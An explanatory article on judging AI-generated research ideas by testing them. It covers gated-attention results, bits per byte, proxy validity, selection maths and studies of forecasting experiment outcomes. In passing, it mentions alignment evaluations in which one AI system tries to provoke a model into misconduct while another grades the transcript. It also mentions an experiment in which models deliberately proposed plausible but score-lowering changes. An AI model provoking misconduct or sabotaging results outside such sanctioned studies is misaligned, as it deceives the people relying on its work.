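# Evaluating AI-generated suggestions through measurable results: architecture proposals and other ideas that are easier to test than to judge

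## Testing a suggestion instead of judging it

Evaluating an idea through measurable results means trying it out and scoring what happens, instead of asking an expert whether it is sound. This suits suggestions that nobody can reliably judge by reading them but whose effects can be measured. AI systems can now produce many such suggestions. Changes to the architecture of a neural network (the layout of its computations) are the clearest case. Specialists can argue about a new layer for weeks, but they can also train a network that contains it and measure how well it performs. Drug discovery, materials science and computing rely on the same method, which works equally well for ideas from people and from machines.

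### One gate, five positions

Most language models today are transformers, networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the token that comes next. Their attention layers bring in information from earlier in the text. For every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the current query with the earlier keys to get a set of weights, adds up the values in proportion to those weights, and sends the sum through a final output step. Now suppose that somebody, or some model, suggests a gate: a rule that multiplies some of these numbers by factors between 0 and 1, which the layer computes afresh for each token. Write $Y$ for the numbers to be gated, $X$ for the layer's input and $W$ for a table of learned weights. The gated result is

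$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

The gate could act on the queries, the keys, the values, the weighted sum or the final output, and the formula doesn't determine which. A specialist can find a reason for each place. For example, a gate on the keys might hide irrelevant tokens, and a gate on the output might damp a layer that contributes little. Gates have worked in other kinds of network since the 1990s, but neither that precedent nor the specialist's reasons show which of the five places is best.

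*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested them all. The models had about 15 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, with about 2.5 billion active for any one token. Each model was trained on 400 billion tokens. The researchers then measured perplexity on text held out from training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

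| Change to the attention layer | Parameters added (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| Gate on the queries | 201 | 5.981 |
| Gate on the keys | 25 | 6.016 |
| Gate on the values | 25 | 5.820 |
| Gate on the weighted sum | 201 | 5.761 |
| Gate on the final output | 100 | 6.017 |
| No gate, more query heads | 201 | 5.953 |

The last row is there to check whether a gated model does better only because it is bigger. Extra query heads, which are parallel copies of the query computation, add as many parameters as the gate on the queries and help more. The gate on the weighted sum does much better than both. A smaller version of it, with one factor per head and only 1.6 million extra parameters, still reached 5.792.

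The explanation came after the measurements. The step that produces the values and the final output step are both linear, so together they are equivalent to a single, less expressive linear step. A gate prevents this if it sits between the two steps, but not if it comes after both. A clever reader could have worked this out from the equations alone, but the argument equally supports gating the values and gating the weighted sum. To distinguish between those two options, Qiu and colleagues had to examine the trained gates, and they found that the better one sets most of its factors close to zero. They tested this explanation too, and perplexity rose back to 5.900 when they restricted the factors to the range from 0.5 to 1.

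Judging architecture changes by reading about them has a poor record more generally. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, cite a 2021 study in which Narang and colleagues re-tested dozens of published changes to the transformer under matched conditions and found that almost none robustly beat the original, though each had seemed good enough to someone to write up. Because judgements made before an idea is implemented and run are so unreliable, trials are worth running even though they can require a lot of resources. The committee that gave the gating paper a best paper award at NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, pointed to its more than thirty experiments and said that such work is possible only with industrial-scale computing.

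### What a training run yields

The basic score of a language model is its validation loss, the average prediction error on held-out text. At each position in the text, the evaluator records the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the mean of these values, and perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. The gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, which is a drop in loss of about 0.045.

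A loss per token allows a fair comparison only between models that cut text into tokens in the same way. A tokenizer with a large vocabulary produces fewer, longer tokens, and each of them is harder to predict. The usual remedy is bits per byte, which spreads the total loss over the bytes of the text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{loss per token}}{\ln 2}.$$

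Parameter Golf, a public contest that OpenAI opened in March 2026, ranked entries by bits per byte alone. Entrants had to fit a language model and its training code into 16 megabytes and train the model in under ten minutes on eight H100 processors. The organisers' starting model scored 1.2244 bits per byte with a tokenizer that averages about 2.4 bytes per token, which is a loss of about 2.04 per token. At the same bits per byte, a model with the contest's larger vocabulary, which averages about 3.7 bytes per token, would have a loss of 3.14 per token. Entrants sent in 2,037 code submissions, and in six weeks the best verified score fell to 1.058. Paudel and Sheshappanavar later counted 84 techniques in the submissions, and nobody had to judge the merits of these techniques to run the contest.

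*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte is not quite independent of the tokenizer, contrary to the common view. The paper considers models that have learned nothing and give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. If bits per byte were independent of the tokenizer, all such models would tie, but the score on English web text is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens and worse at smaller or larger sizes. This matters for a proposal that changes the tokenizer, but not for one that adds a gate, because the tokenizer then stays the same and bits per byte is just the loss times a constant.

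Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on a training run. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which puts each of the gating runs at about 6 × 10²¹. The baseline is the existing method that evaluators compare a proposal against, here the same model without a gate. The comparison also has to allow for luck, because training starts from random parameter values. A number called the seed determines those values, and two runs that differ only in their seeds end with slightly different losses. The gain of 0.010 from gating the keys could be luck. The gain of 0.265 from gating the weighted sum is harder to attribute to luck, since four other gate variants in the same position also landed between 5.79 and 5.83.

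### Which suggestions a test can settle

Two questions sort suggestions of every kind: can a competent person judge this one in advance, and can anybody test it?

Some suggestions can be both judged and tested. If a loop in a program stops one item too early, a programmer can see that the proposed correction is right, and can also run the program to confirm it. Other suggestions can be judged but should not be tested, such as an AI agent's plan that would plainly injure someone. The gate is hard to judge but straightforward to test, and the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* calls tasks with this sort of score "number-go-up". Some suggestions can't readily be judged or tested, such as a conceptual argument that a future AI system would stay honest. Evaluating that argument is an example of what *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy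 tasks.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before he moved to Anthropic, made a related distinction in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). He considered yes-or-no questions about an AI system's work that have a true answer nobody has readily available, and named two established ways to measure progress on them. In an outcome-based evaluation, researchers run the code or perform the experiment and observe what happens. In a sandwiching evaluation, they pay a more expert person for better answers than the ordinary judges can give. It is called sandwiching because the AI system under study sits between the ordinary judges and the expert.

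Leike expects both sandwiching and outcome-based evaluation to reach their limits. Sandwiching needs someone who knows more than the system, and at some point no such person will exist. Outcome-based evaluation doesn't need a more knowledgeable judge, but many questions have no good outcome to observe, and some have an outcome that nobody wants to cause. His example was whether a human was harmed in the course of an agent's actions.

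An experiment that Leike described shows how much judging and testing can differ, even in an easy setting. His team at OpenAI took model-written solutions to coding tasks, which test cases had already sorted into passes and failures, and asked people to tell them apart without running the code or writing tests. Judges who had help from a model trained to point out bugs did better on average than those who didn't, but the error bars were too wide to rule out chance.

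The empirical sciences have relied on outcomes for the same reason. Some ideas solve a concrete problem or correctly predict the result of an experiment, and others don't, so a community can move towards truths that none of its members could have certified beforehand. But outcomes are not the only guide, since philosophy manages without experiments and several sciences keep making progress for long periods without new data.

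What can be tested also changes as people build new measures. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from inside Anthropic, reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after much of a year's effort, but it also lists parts of alignment research that have become measurable. To measure how well a finished model behaves, for example, one AI system now tries to provoke the model into misconduct and another grades the transcript. The essay calls the resulting score the best available but very imperfect, which is normal for such scores.

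### Proposal, proxy and target

It is easy to confuse the proposal, the target and the proxy. The proposal is the change itself, such as a gate on the weighted sum. The target is what the evaluator cares about, which here is the quality and cost of a full-size model trained with the gate. The proxy is what the evaluator measures instead, in this case the perplexity of a 15-billion-parameter model after training on 400 billion tokens. A test measures only the proxy, so the evaluator needs separate evidence that an improvement in the proxy carries over to the target.

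In the gating experiments, the gate lowered the perplexity of a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, from 7.499 to 7.404 after 400 billion training tokens and from 6.180 to 6.130 after 3.5 trillion. The gain therefore shrank by about half but persisted through much longer training. Alibaba later used the gate in its Qwen3-Next models, which suggests confidence in it, since Alibaba pays for the training, but adoption is not a controlled comparison. Other measures can also rank models differently than perplexity does. On C-Eval, a test of knowledge in Chinese, an ungated model with extra parameters scored 63.19, while the model with the best gate scored 62.20 despite having better perplexity.

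A proxy can improve without any change to the model. Early in Parameter Golf, entrants changed how they scored the held-out text, giving each token at least 960 tokens of preceding context, where many had previously had far fewer. Bits per byte fell by 0.032 with the same trained model, and the evaluation took sixteen times as many passes through it.

Predictive validity measures how closely a proxy tracks the target. It is the correlation, across proposals, between the score on the proxy and the value on the target. Schaeffer and Koyejo took 85 versions of one network that differed in their tokenizers and compared each version's bits per byte on four benchmarks with its score on the same benchmarks. Lower bits per byte is better, so a useful proxy would show a correlation near -1. The correlations were only -0.30 for school mathematics, -0.28 and -0.22 for two programming tests, and +0.02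 for grammar. Noise in the benchmark scores pulls such correlations towards zero, but the grammar scores were the least noisy of the four. Bits per byte may still be a useful proxy for proposals that leave the tokenizer alone, because predictive validity depends on the set of proposals as well as the proxy, and a figure from one set need not carry over to another.

### What selection on a proxy gains

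Suppose an AI system generates $N$ proposals, an evaluator scores them all on a proxy, and the top scorer goes forward. How good should anyone expect it to be on the target? Measure both quantities in standard deviations from the average proposal, with higher meaning better, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. Then

$$\text{target} = r \times \text{proxy} + \sqrt{1-r^2} \times \text{noise},$$

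where the noise is independent of the proxy and averages zero. Choosing the highest proxy score does nothing to the noise on average. The expected target value of the winner is therefore

$$r \times m(N),$$

where $m(N)$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution: about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Predictive validity $r$ | 10 proposals | 100 proposals | 1,000 proposals |
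|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 1.76 | 2.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 2.26 | 2.92 |

At $r$ = 0.5, going from 100 proposals to 1,000 raises the expected result from 1.25 to 1.62. Staying at 100 and improving the proxy to $r$ = 0.7 raises it to 1.76. Matching that with the weaker proxy would take about 2,600 proposals, because $m(N)$ grows ever more slowly as $N$ increases, while the result rises in direct proportion to $r$. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) applies decision theory to a similar trade-off in drug discovery, where the inflation-adjusted cost of research per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 despite enormous technical gains.

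Better proxies usually take more resources per proposal, and the formula can show whether they are worth it. Suppose a compute budget covers either 1,000 short training runs with $r$ = 0.5 or 100 runs that are ten times as long. The long runs are the better choice if they raise $r$ above roughly 0.65. Repeating each run with several seeds and averaging the scores also raises $r$ by reducing chance variation in the proxy, but it doesn't fix a proxy that measures the wrong thing.

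The formula gives an average, and individual winners vary widely around it. With 100 proposals and $r$ = 0.5, the top scorer has about an 8% chance of being worse on the target than the average proposal. Its proxy score will also be inflated, at 2.51 standard deviations compared with an expected 1.25 on the target. Both figures are measured from the average proposal, which may be well below the baseline. If most changes do harm and the baseline is 1.5 standard deviations above the average proposal, a winner at the expected 1.25 is worse than the baseline.

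The estimate $r \times m(N)$ assumes that proxy scores and target values are jointly normal. It can be far too high or too low if a few proposals are worth vastly more than the rest, or if the proxy stops tracking the target among the very highest scores. It also assumes that the proposals are independent draws from one pool. A hundred variations on the same idea from a language model amount to far fewer than a hundred independent draws, and a system that uses early results to steer later proposals changes the pool as it goes. Finally, $r$ has to be estimated from a set of proposals with both a proxy score and a target value, and for full-size models each target value requires a full-size training run.

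## How well experts and models predict which ideas will work

An advance judgement is an assessment of a proposal made before anyone implements and runs it. It takes minutes instead of days of computing, so an evaluator can use it as a quick proxy for the measured result. Like any proxy, it is useful only if it has predictive validity, which researchers measure by collecting the judgements first and the results afterwards.

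### Reviewers' scores before and after the work

A group at Stanford University did this with human judges in two studies. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in language processing to write one research idea each. A large language model (LLM), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced competing ideas on the same topics. It wrote 4,000 candidates per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked those to find the best. All the ideas were about prompting, meaning better ways to instruct an existing language model, so that another researcher could later carry them out on a small budget. Every idea followed one template, and a model rewrote them all in one style to hide their source. Then 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10.

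The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, at 5.64 on average against 4.84. They also expected the AI ideas to be slightly more effective (5.47 against 5.13), though chance could explain that difference. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with those for feasibility (0.10).

The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. Si and colleagues repeatedly split them into two halves and used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarter of ideas. The other half agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% in a 2021 NeurIPS experiment and 71.9% for 2024 submissions to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers could read the results. Low agreement limits accuracy, since two reviewers who place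 the same idea at opposite ends can't both be right. Even the best of five automatic judges matched the human reviewers only 53.3% of the time.

For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and AI had written 24. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea within their preferred topics and didn't know its source. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, and each delivered working code and a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the method itself. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of each idea, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

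| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the experiments, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, but this difference is not statistically significant when the analysis uses one average score per idea, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. The reviewers' original preference for the AI ideas did disappear after the experiments. Individual ideas' scores before and after the experiments were mostly only weakly correlated, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

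The first reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The later reviewers could see that some methods barely improved on a simple prompt, and they also noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics, heavy computing requirements and a lack of analysis. A careful reader could have caught several of these faults in the proposal, but only testing a method could show that it brought no improvement.

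Six of the AI ideas included evaluations by human participants, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers who carried out the ideas used automatic scoring instead to save money and time. A reviewer of one of these ideas had described the use of native speakers as a possible major contribution. When Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without the six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

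Part of the fall is probably an effect of sampling. The 24 AI ideas had started at 6.00 for effectiveness, while AI ideas as a whole had averaged about 5.5 in 2024. The 19 human ideas had started at 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all human ideas. New reviewers would probably have scored both groups closer to those averages even without any experiments. However, this could explain at most about 0.8 of the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' changes in effectiveness. A more basic limitation is that the final scores are still opinions, although about results.

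### Training a model to pick the winner

Choosing between two ideas removes that limitation, because benchmark results show who was right. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas whose results were reported in the same conference paper. The task was to predict which idea won on more of the benchmarks. Human annotators checked the 1,585 pairs in the test set. At least one idea in each pair appeared after June 2024, when the training data of GPT-4.1, the model under test, ended.

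Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 other pairs of ideas and gave it a tool that finds and summarises older papers. The resulting system chose correctly in 77% of cases. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% with the same tool, and other leading models of the time did similarly. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and counted the answer as correct only if it was right both times. Under this rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that chose arbitrarily but stuck to its choice would score 50%. The researchers describe 52% as no better than guessing, but that score could come from a consistent model with no skill or an inconsistent model with some.

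Human experts did no better than chance. On 45 harder pairs of ideas from language processing, the majority vote of five specialists per topic, 25 people in all, was right in 22 cases (48.9%), while the trained system was right in 29 (64.4%). The best specialist on each topic, identified afterwards from the same answers, reached 60.0%. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. When the more mathematical idea was the worse one, its complexity often misled the experts. The size of the system's lead is uncertain because there were only 45 pairs and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each answer.

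A trained system could do well by learning superficial cues. For example, researchers usually report that their own method won, so a model could pick whichever idea looks newer. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy barely depended on whether the newer idea was the winner. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible cues and tested 289 of them. Average accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where a cue favoured the winner and 68.5% on pairs where it didn't, so the cues explain some, but not most, of the system's success.

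The system also made predictions for 33 pairs from the unpublished Stanford projects and got 21 right (63.6%). No model could have had access to those results in advance. But each pair compared a new idea with its own baseline, so a fixed rule, such as always picking the baseline, could also score well above half.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, showed that a much smaller model can learn the task. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 20.1% before training and 77.1% after it, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. The scoring rule was again the strict one, under which random answers would score 25%. The trained model was right on 71% of pairs whose scores lay about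 one standard deviation apart and on about 85% of pairs with wider gaps.

The same model's skill carried over only partly to 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, where its accuracy fell to 45.7%. GPT-5's accuracy also fell, to 46.0%, so these pairs may just be harder. A version of the small model trained to reason before answering reached 67.5% on the test set of Wen and colleagues, but it often justified a choice by saying that one idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

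### Telling sound plans from weak ones

An evaluator might judge only whether the planned experiment could show that an idea had succeeded, without predicting whether it will. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on this judgement with 1,099 proposals. The researchers reconstructed the proposals from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026, leaving out the results. The papers' original reviewers had scored their soundness, and the researchers used only papers on which those reviewers largely agreed.

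With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the weak ones. With a stricter prompt, which told them to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the weak ones. The gap between the two approval rates was about 18 percentage points with the first prompt and 16 with the second, so the stricter prompt made the models approve fewer proposals without making them better at telling sound ones from weak ones. GPT-5.4, which had separated them best under the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal under the strict one.

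The original reviewers had seen complete papers, so their scores might reflect results that the models were not given. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers labeled weak. But the models can catch gross errors. When Ho's team inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%.

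### Forecasting the results of 288 ideas

Knowing how large each idea's gain is likely to be helps in deciding which ideas to try. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, therefore asked models to predict a score. The eight tasks came from MLE-bench, a collection of past machine-learning contests, and included recognising dog breeds in photographs and estimating taxi fares in New York. For each task, they started from a working solution that would have placed near the middle of the contest's leaderboard.

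For each task, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 then each proposed four changes to the starting solution and two further changes to each of the four results. This made 12 ideas per model per task and 288 in total. The model that proposed an idea also wrote the code for it, and the evaluator ran the code once, for at most 15 minutes. For half of the ideas, the models were told to improve the score. For the other half, they were told to suggest something a competent researcher might propose in good faith but that would probably make the score worse. This gave the forecasters a wide range of outcomes to predict. Some runs failed and some forecasts were unusable, which left 269 ideas for analysis.

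Five models each received the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact change to the code, then predicted the new score. Because the tasks use different measures, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual score changes on that task.

| Forecasting model | $R^2$ | $\sqrt{R^2}$ | Slope | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
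| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 69% |

$R^2$ is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes, so its square root is the predictive validity $r$ of the forecasts. This gives a simple way to read it. By the selection formula, the idea that the model ranks first is on average $r \times m(N)$ standard deviations better than the average idea, while the best of the $N$ ideas is $m(N)$ better. The ratio is

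$$\frac{r \times m(N)}{m(N)} = r = \sqrt{R^2}.$$

Someone who runs only the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks first can expect about 70% of the gain from the best idea. With ten ideas to choose from, that is a gain of 1.08 standard deviations instead of 1.54. If Kimi K3 ranks the ideas instead, the expected gain is 36% of the best idea's, or 0.55 standard deviations.

The slope describes how the size of the predictions relates to the size of the results. When an idea actually raised the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2σ on average, and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models systematically underestimate large changes. This is true, but it doesn't follow that a user should scale the predictions up. Any forecaster with incomplete information should make cautious predictions, and for a perfectly calibrated one the slope would equal $R^2$. What a user needs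 is the reverse relation, the actual change to expect for each unit of predicted change:

$$\frac{R^2}{\text{slope}} = \frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80.$$

When a model predicts a gain of 1σ, the best estimate of the actual gain is about 0.8σ for Opus 5.5 and about 0.6σ for Kimi K3. The models fail to predict how large the biggest successes and failures will be, but their individual predictions are, if anything, too extreme.

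The 82% for direction should be compared with the roughly 74% that a forecaster would get by knowing only whether the proposing model aimed to raise or lower the score, and assuming it succeeded. That figure is an average over the three models and both instructions. The forecasters weren't told the aim, although the wording of an idea may have hinted at it. In ordinary research every proposal aims to improve the score, so the outcomes are less spread out and a forecaster would probably achieve a lower $R^2$. The direction is still uncertain in that case, since 88% of the ideas Fable 5.1 meant as improvements raised the score, but only 52% of Kimi K3's did.

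The models' predictions ranged from nearly exact to wrong about whether an idea would help or hurt. In a contest to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed, one idea was to add a column recording whether the giver's username is known, which nearly reveals whether the request succeeded. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ and the actual gain was 2.75σ, while Kimi K3 predicted a loss. In the dog breed task, GPT-6 Astra suggested a stronger penalty on large parameter values in the initial classifier but expected it to do harm. Opus 5.5 agreed and predicted a loss of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ.

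Accuracy varied just as much between tasks. Opus 5.5's $R^2$ was 0.94 on the task of recognising toxic comments and 0.39 on recognising dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Each idea was run only once, so some of the unexplained variation is chance that no forecaster could predict.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether models favour their own ideas and found no sign of it. Models' forecasts for their own ideas were only 0.01σ more optimistic than other models' forecasts for the same ideas, with a 95% interval from −0.06σ to +0.08σ. In a separate test of whether the results depend on which model writes the code, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 both implemented the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results were within 0.25σ of each other.

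### Forecasts from past experiments

The forecasters in that test had no earlier results on the task to learn from, whereas a laboratory that has worked on one training recipe for months has many. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such records help with prediction. In robotics and game-playing, a world model predicts the consequences of an action. A research world model is a language model that predicts the consequences of an experiment. It reads a description of the current set-up, a proposed change and a list of past experiments with their results, then estimates the gain from the change.

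The researchers assembled 2,653 experiments from nine set-ups. Six of the set-ups involved training small language models from scratch, with changes that ranged from single settings to the architecture. The other three involved training existing models further or making a model run faster. In five of the nine set-ups, the researchers held back some experiments and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict their gains. The mean rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.506 without records and 0.774 with records from the same set-up. Going by the selection formula, an improvement of that size helps more than going from 100 proposals to 1,000.

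Records mattered more than the choice of model or the amount of reasoning. The researchers tested 13 language models on one of the set-ups, a 100-million-parameter version of the open model OLMo 3. The weakest result with records (0.638) was better than the strongest without them (0.621). Raising Opus 5 from low to maximum reasoning effort increased its correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, whereas adding records at low effort increased it to 0.892.

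Records from other recipes helped less. In five recipes for training models from scratch, Opus 5 reached 0.628 with no records and 0.729 with records from the other four. One reason is that a change can help one recipe and hurt another. For example, one change to a recipe called Nanochat was a variant of Muon, an optimizer (a rule for turning a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters). Most changes of this kind had produced gains in the other recipes, so a simple statistical method that predicts from the most similar past changes forecast a gain of 0.018 bits per byte. The result was a loss of 0.036. Nanochat already used Muon, so the variant couldn't bring the benefit of switching to it. With the recipe's description but no records, Opus 5 predicted a loss of 0.035.

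The records show what happened elsewhere, and the example shows that a reader who understands the recipe can tell whether those results apply here. But producing the records takes a lot of computing time. The 2,653 experiments took 171,862 hours on H100 processors, or about 65 hours each, so the improved forecasts save compute only for someone who has already run many trials.

### Why the results differ

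Results range from experts predicting no better than chance to rank correlations near 0.9. Some of the difference comes from what the forecaster had to predict. A short description of a prompting method leaves out many details, including how well someone will carry it out. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the forecasters saw the exact code, and the three strongest did worse without it. Wang and colleagues kept the recipe and the measure fixed, so each new change resembled earlier ones. Predicting across fields and benchmarks is harder, and Mule and colleagues' small model did worse outside language processing.

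Contamination is another reason, since a model that read about a result during training can recall it instead of predicting it. Wen and colleagues guarded against this with a cut-off date, but Mule and colleagues' main test set covers the same years as their training set, and the underlying model may have read many of the papers. The results in the October 2026 studies came from new experiments, but the eight contests Bansal and colleagues used are old and well known, and a model may remember which tricks won them. Contamination does not seem to explain the leniency towards weak plans, since Ho and colleagues found a similar rate of false approvals when they used only papers from 2026 and models whose training data ended earlier.

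The automatic judges that did so badly in 2024 were also several generations older than Opus 5.5, and the experts who scored at chance were judging pairs of published methods rather than small changes to code. These figures therefore don't establish that current models predict better than human researchers would on the same 288 ideas.

For a new architecture, such as a gate in an attention layer, the closest evidence is that of Wang and colleagues, because the proposal is a concrete change to a known recipe with a single score. But their models had between 100 and 190 million parameters when trained from scratch. The forecasts predicted the result of a small trial, and that is itself only a proxy for a full-size model. If a forecast carries no information about the target beyond what it says about the trial, the correlations multiply:

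$$r_{\text{forecast, target}} = r_{\text{forecast, trial}} \times r_{\text{trial, target}}.$$

For example, if the forecast's predictive validity for the trial were 0.77 and the trial's for the target were 0.7, the forecast's predictive validity for the target would be 0.54. On this assumption, a forecast can never predict the target better than the trial does.

### Deciding what to run first

A forecast can still save many trials. Wang and colleagues simulated a researcher who has 16 candidate changes and can test only three. In the small OLMo 3 set-up, three random picks missed the best available gain by 0.0132 bits per byte on average. Opus 5's three picks missed it by 0.0028 without records and by 0.0007 with them. In a further simulation of eight rounds, each with 16 new candidates and three trials, the best gain after all 24 trials was 15.8% higher with records from the same set-up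 than without.

A wrong forecast does limited damage if it only determines the order of the trials, because a good idea may still be tested later. If the forecast is used to reject ideas permanently, the good ones it rejects are never tested, and nobody discovers the mistake. The stricter filter that Ho and colleagues tested would have rejected nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals, and Opus 5.5 would have rejected the change that improved dog-breed recognition by one standard deviation.

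It therefore makes sense to use most trials to test the ideas with the best forecasts and to reserve some for ideas picked at random from the rest. The random trials occasionally find a good idea that the forecaster ranked low. They also let the evaluator measure how often the forecaster is wrong about lower-ranked ideas, which isn't possible when only the top-ranked ones are tested.

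## Measuring a gain in training efficiency

After choosing which ideas to run, an evaluator has to decide what would count as a gain. Training efficiency is the model quality reached for a given amount of compute, time or money, so a trial can't settle whether a change improves it until the evaluator chooses which of these to hold fixed. Two evaluators who hold different ones fixed can test the same change, both measure correctly, and disagree about whether it helped.

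### Four ways to score the same change

An evaluator can give the baseline and the changed model the same number of operations, or the same number of minutes on the same machine, and compare their losses. The evaluator can also set a target loss and measure how long each model takes to reach it. The compute multiplier is how many times as much compute the baseline needs to match the changed model.

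| Metric | Held fixed | Result | Changes it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at fixed compute | Operations | Loss | Those that save operations, even if they run slowly on real chips |
| Loss at fixed wall-clock time | Minutes on a stated machine | Loss | Those that suit the machine; on a short clock, those that win early |
| Time to a fixed loss | Target loss and machine | Minutes | Those that suit the machine; with an easy target, those that win early |
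| Compute multiplier | Loss | Ratio of compute | Those that save operations, as with loss at fixed compute |

The number of operations doesn't determine training time on its own, because chips perform some operations faster than others. Processors such as the H100 are fastest on large, regular matrix multiplications, and a change that skips some of that work in an irregular pattern can leave the chip waiting for data. Suppose a change reaches the baseline's loss with 20% fewer operations, but the chip performs them at only 70% of its former speed. The compute multiplier is 1/0.8 = 1.25, yet training takes 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14 times as long. Better code can also halve the training time without removing any operations, in which case loss at fixed compute doesn't improve. Training time is the better guide for someone who has to train a model this month, but compute is better if engineers are likely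 to write faster code for the change later.

The same conflict arises for optimizers such as Muon. Ranganath (2026) points out in *Navigating LLM Valley* that an optimizer may need fewer tokens but make each step slower, or save memory but need more tokens. The standard optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every parameter, which take up about 8 gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters. None of the four metrics counts memory directly, although memory can determine whether a model fits on the available machines.

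A training time means little unless the hardware is also known. MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, compares computing systems by how long they take to train a model to a fixed quality, so some of its rules restrict which training methods entrants can use. In the June 2026 round, NVIDIA reported a time of 2.02 minutes on the test based on DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, using 8,192 processors. That result is a measure of the computing system and provides almost no evidence about the merits of the architecture.

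The cost of reaching a fixed quality combines even more factors. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who maintains a small open training project called nanochat, on the cost of matching OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Training GPT-2 originally took 32 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. Karpathy now exceeds its benchmark score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for about $73. The number of chip-hours fell by a factor of about 220, partly because the newer chips do far more work per hour, and the price per chip-hour fell by a factor of 2.7. A better training method therefore explains only part of the 600-fold saving.

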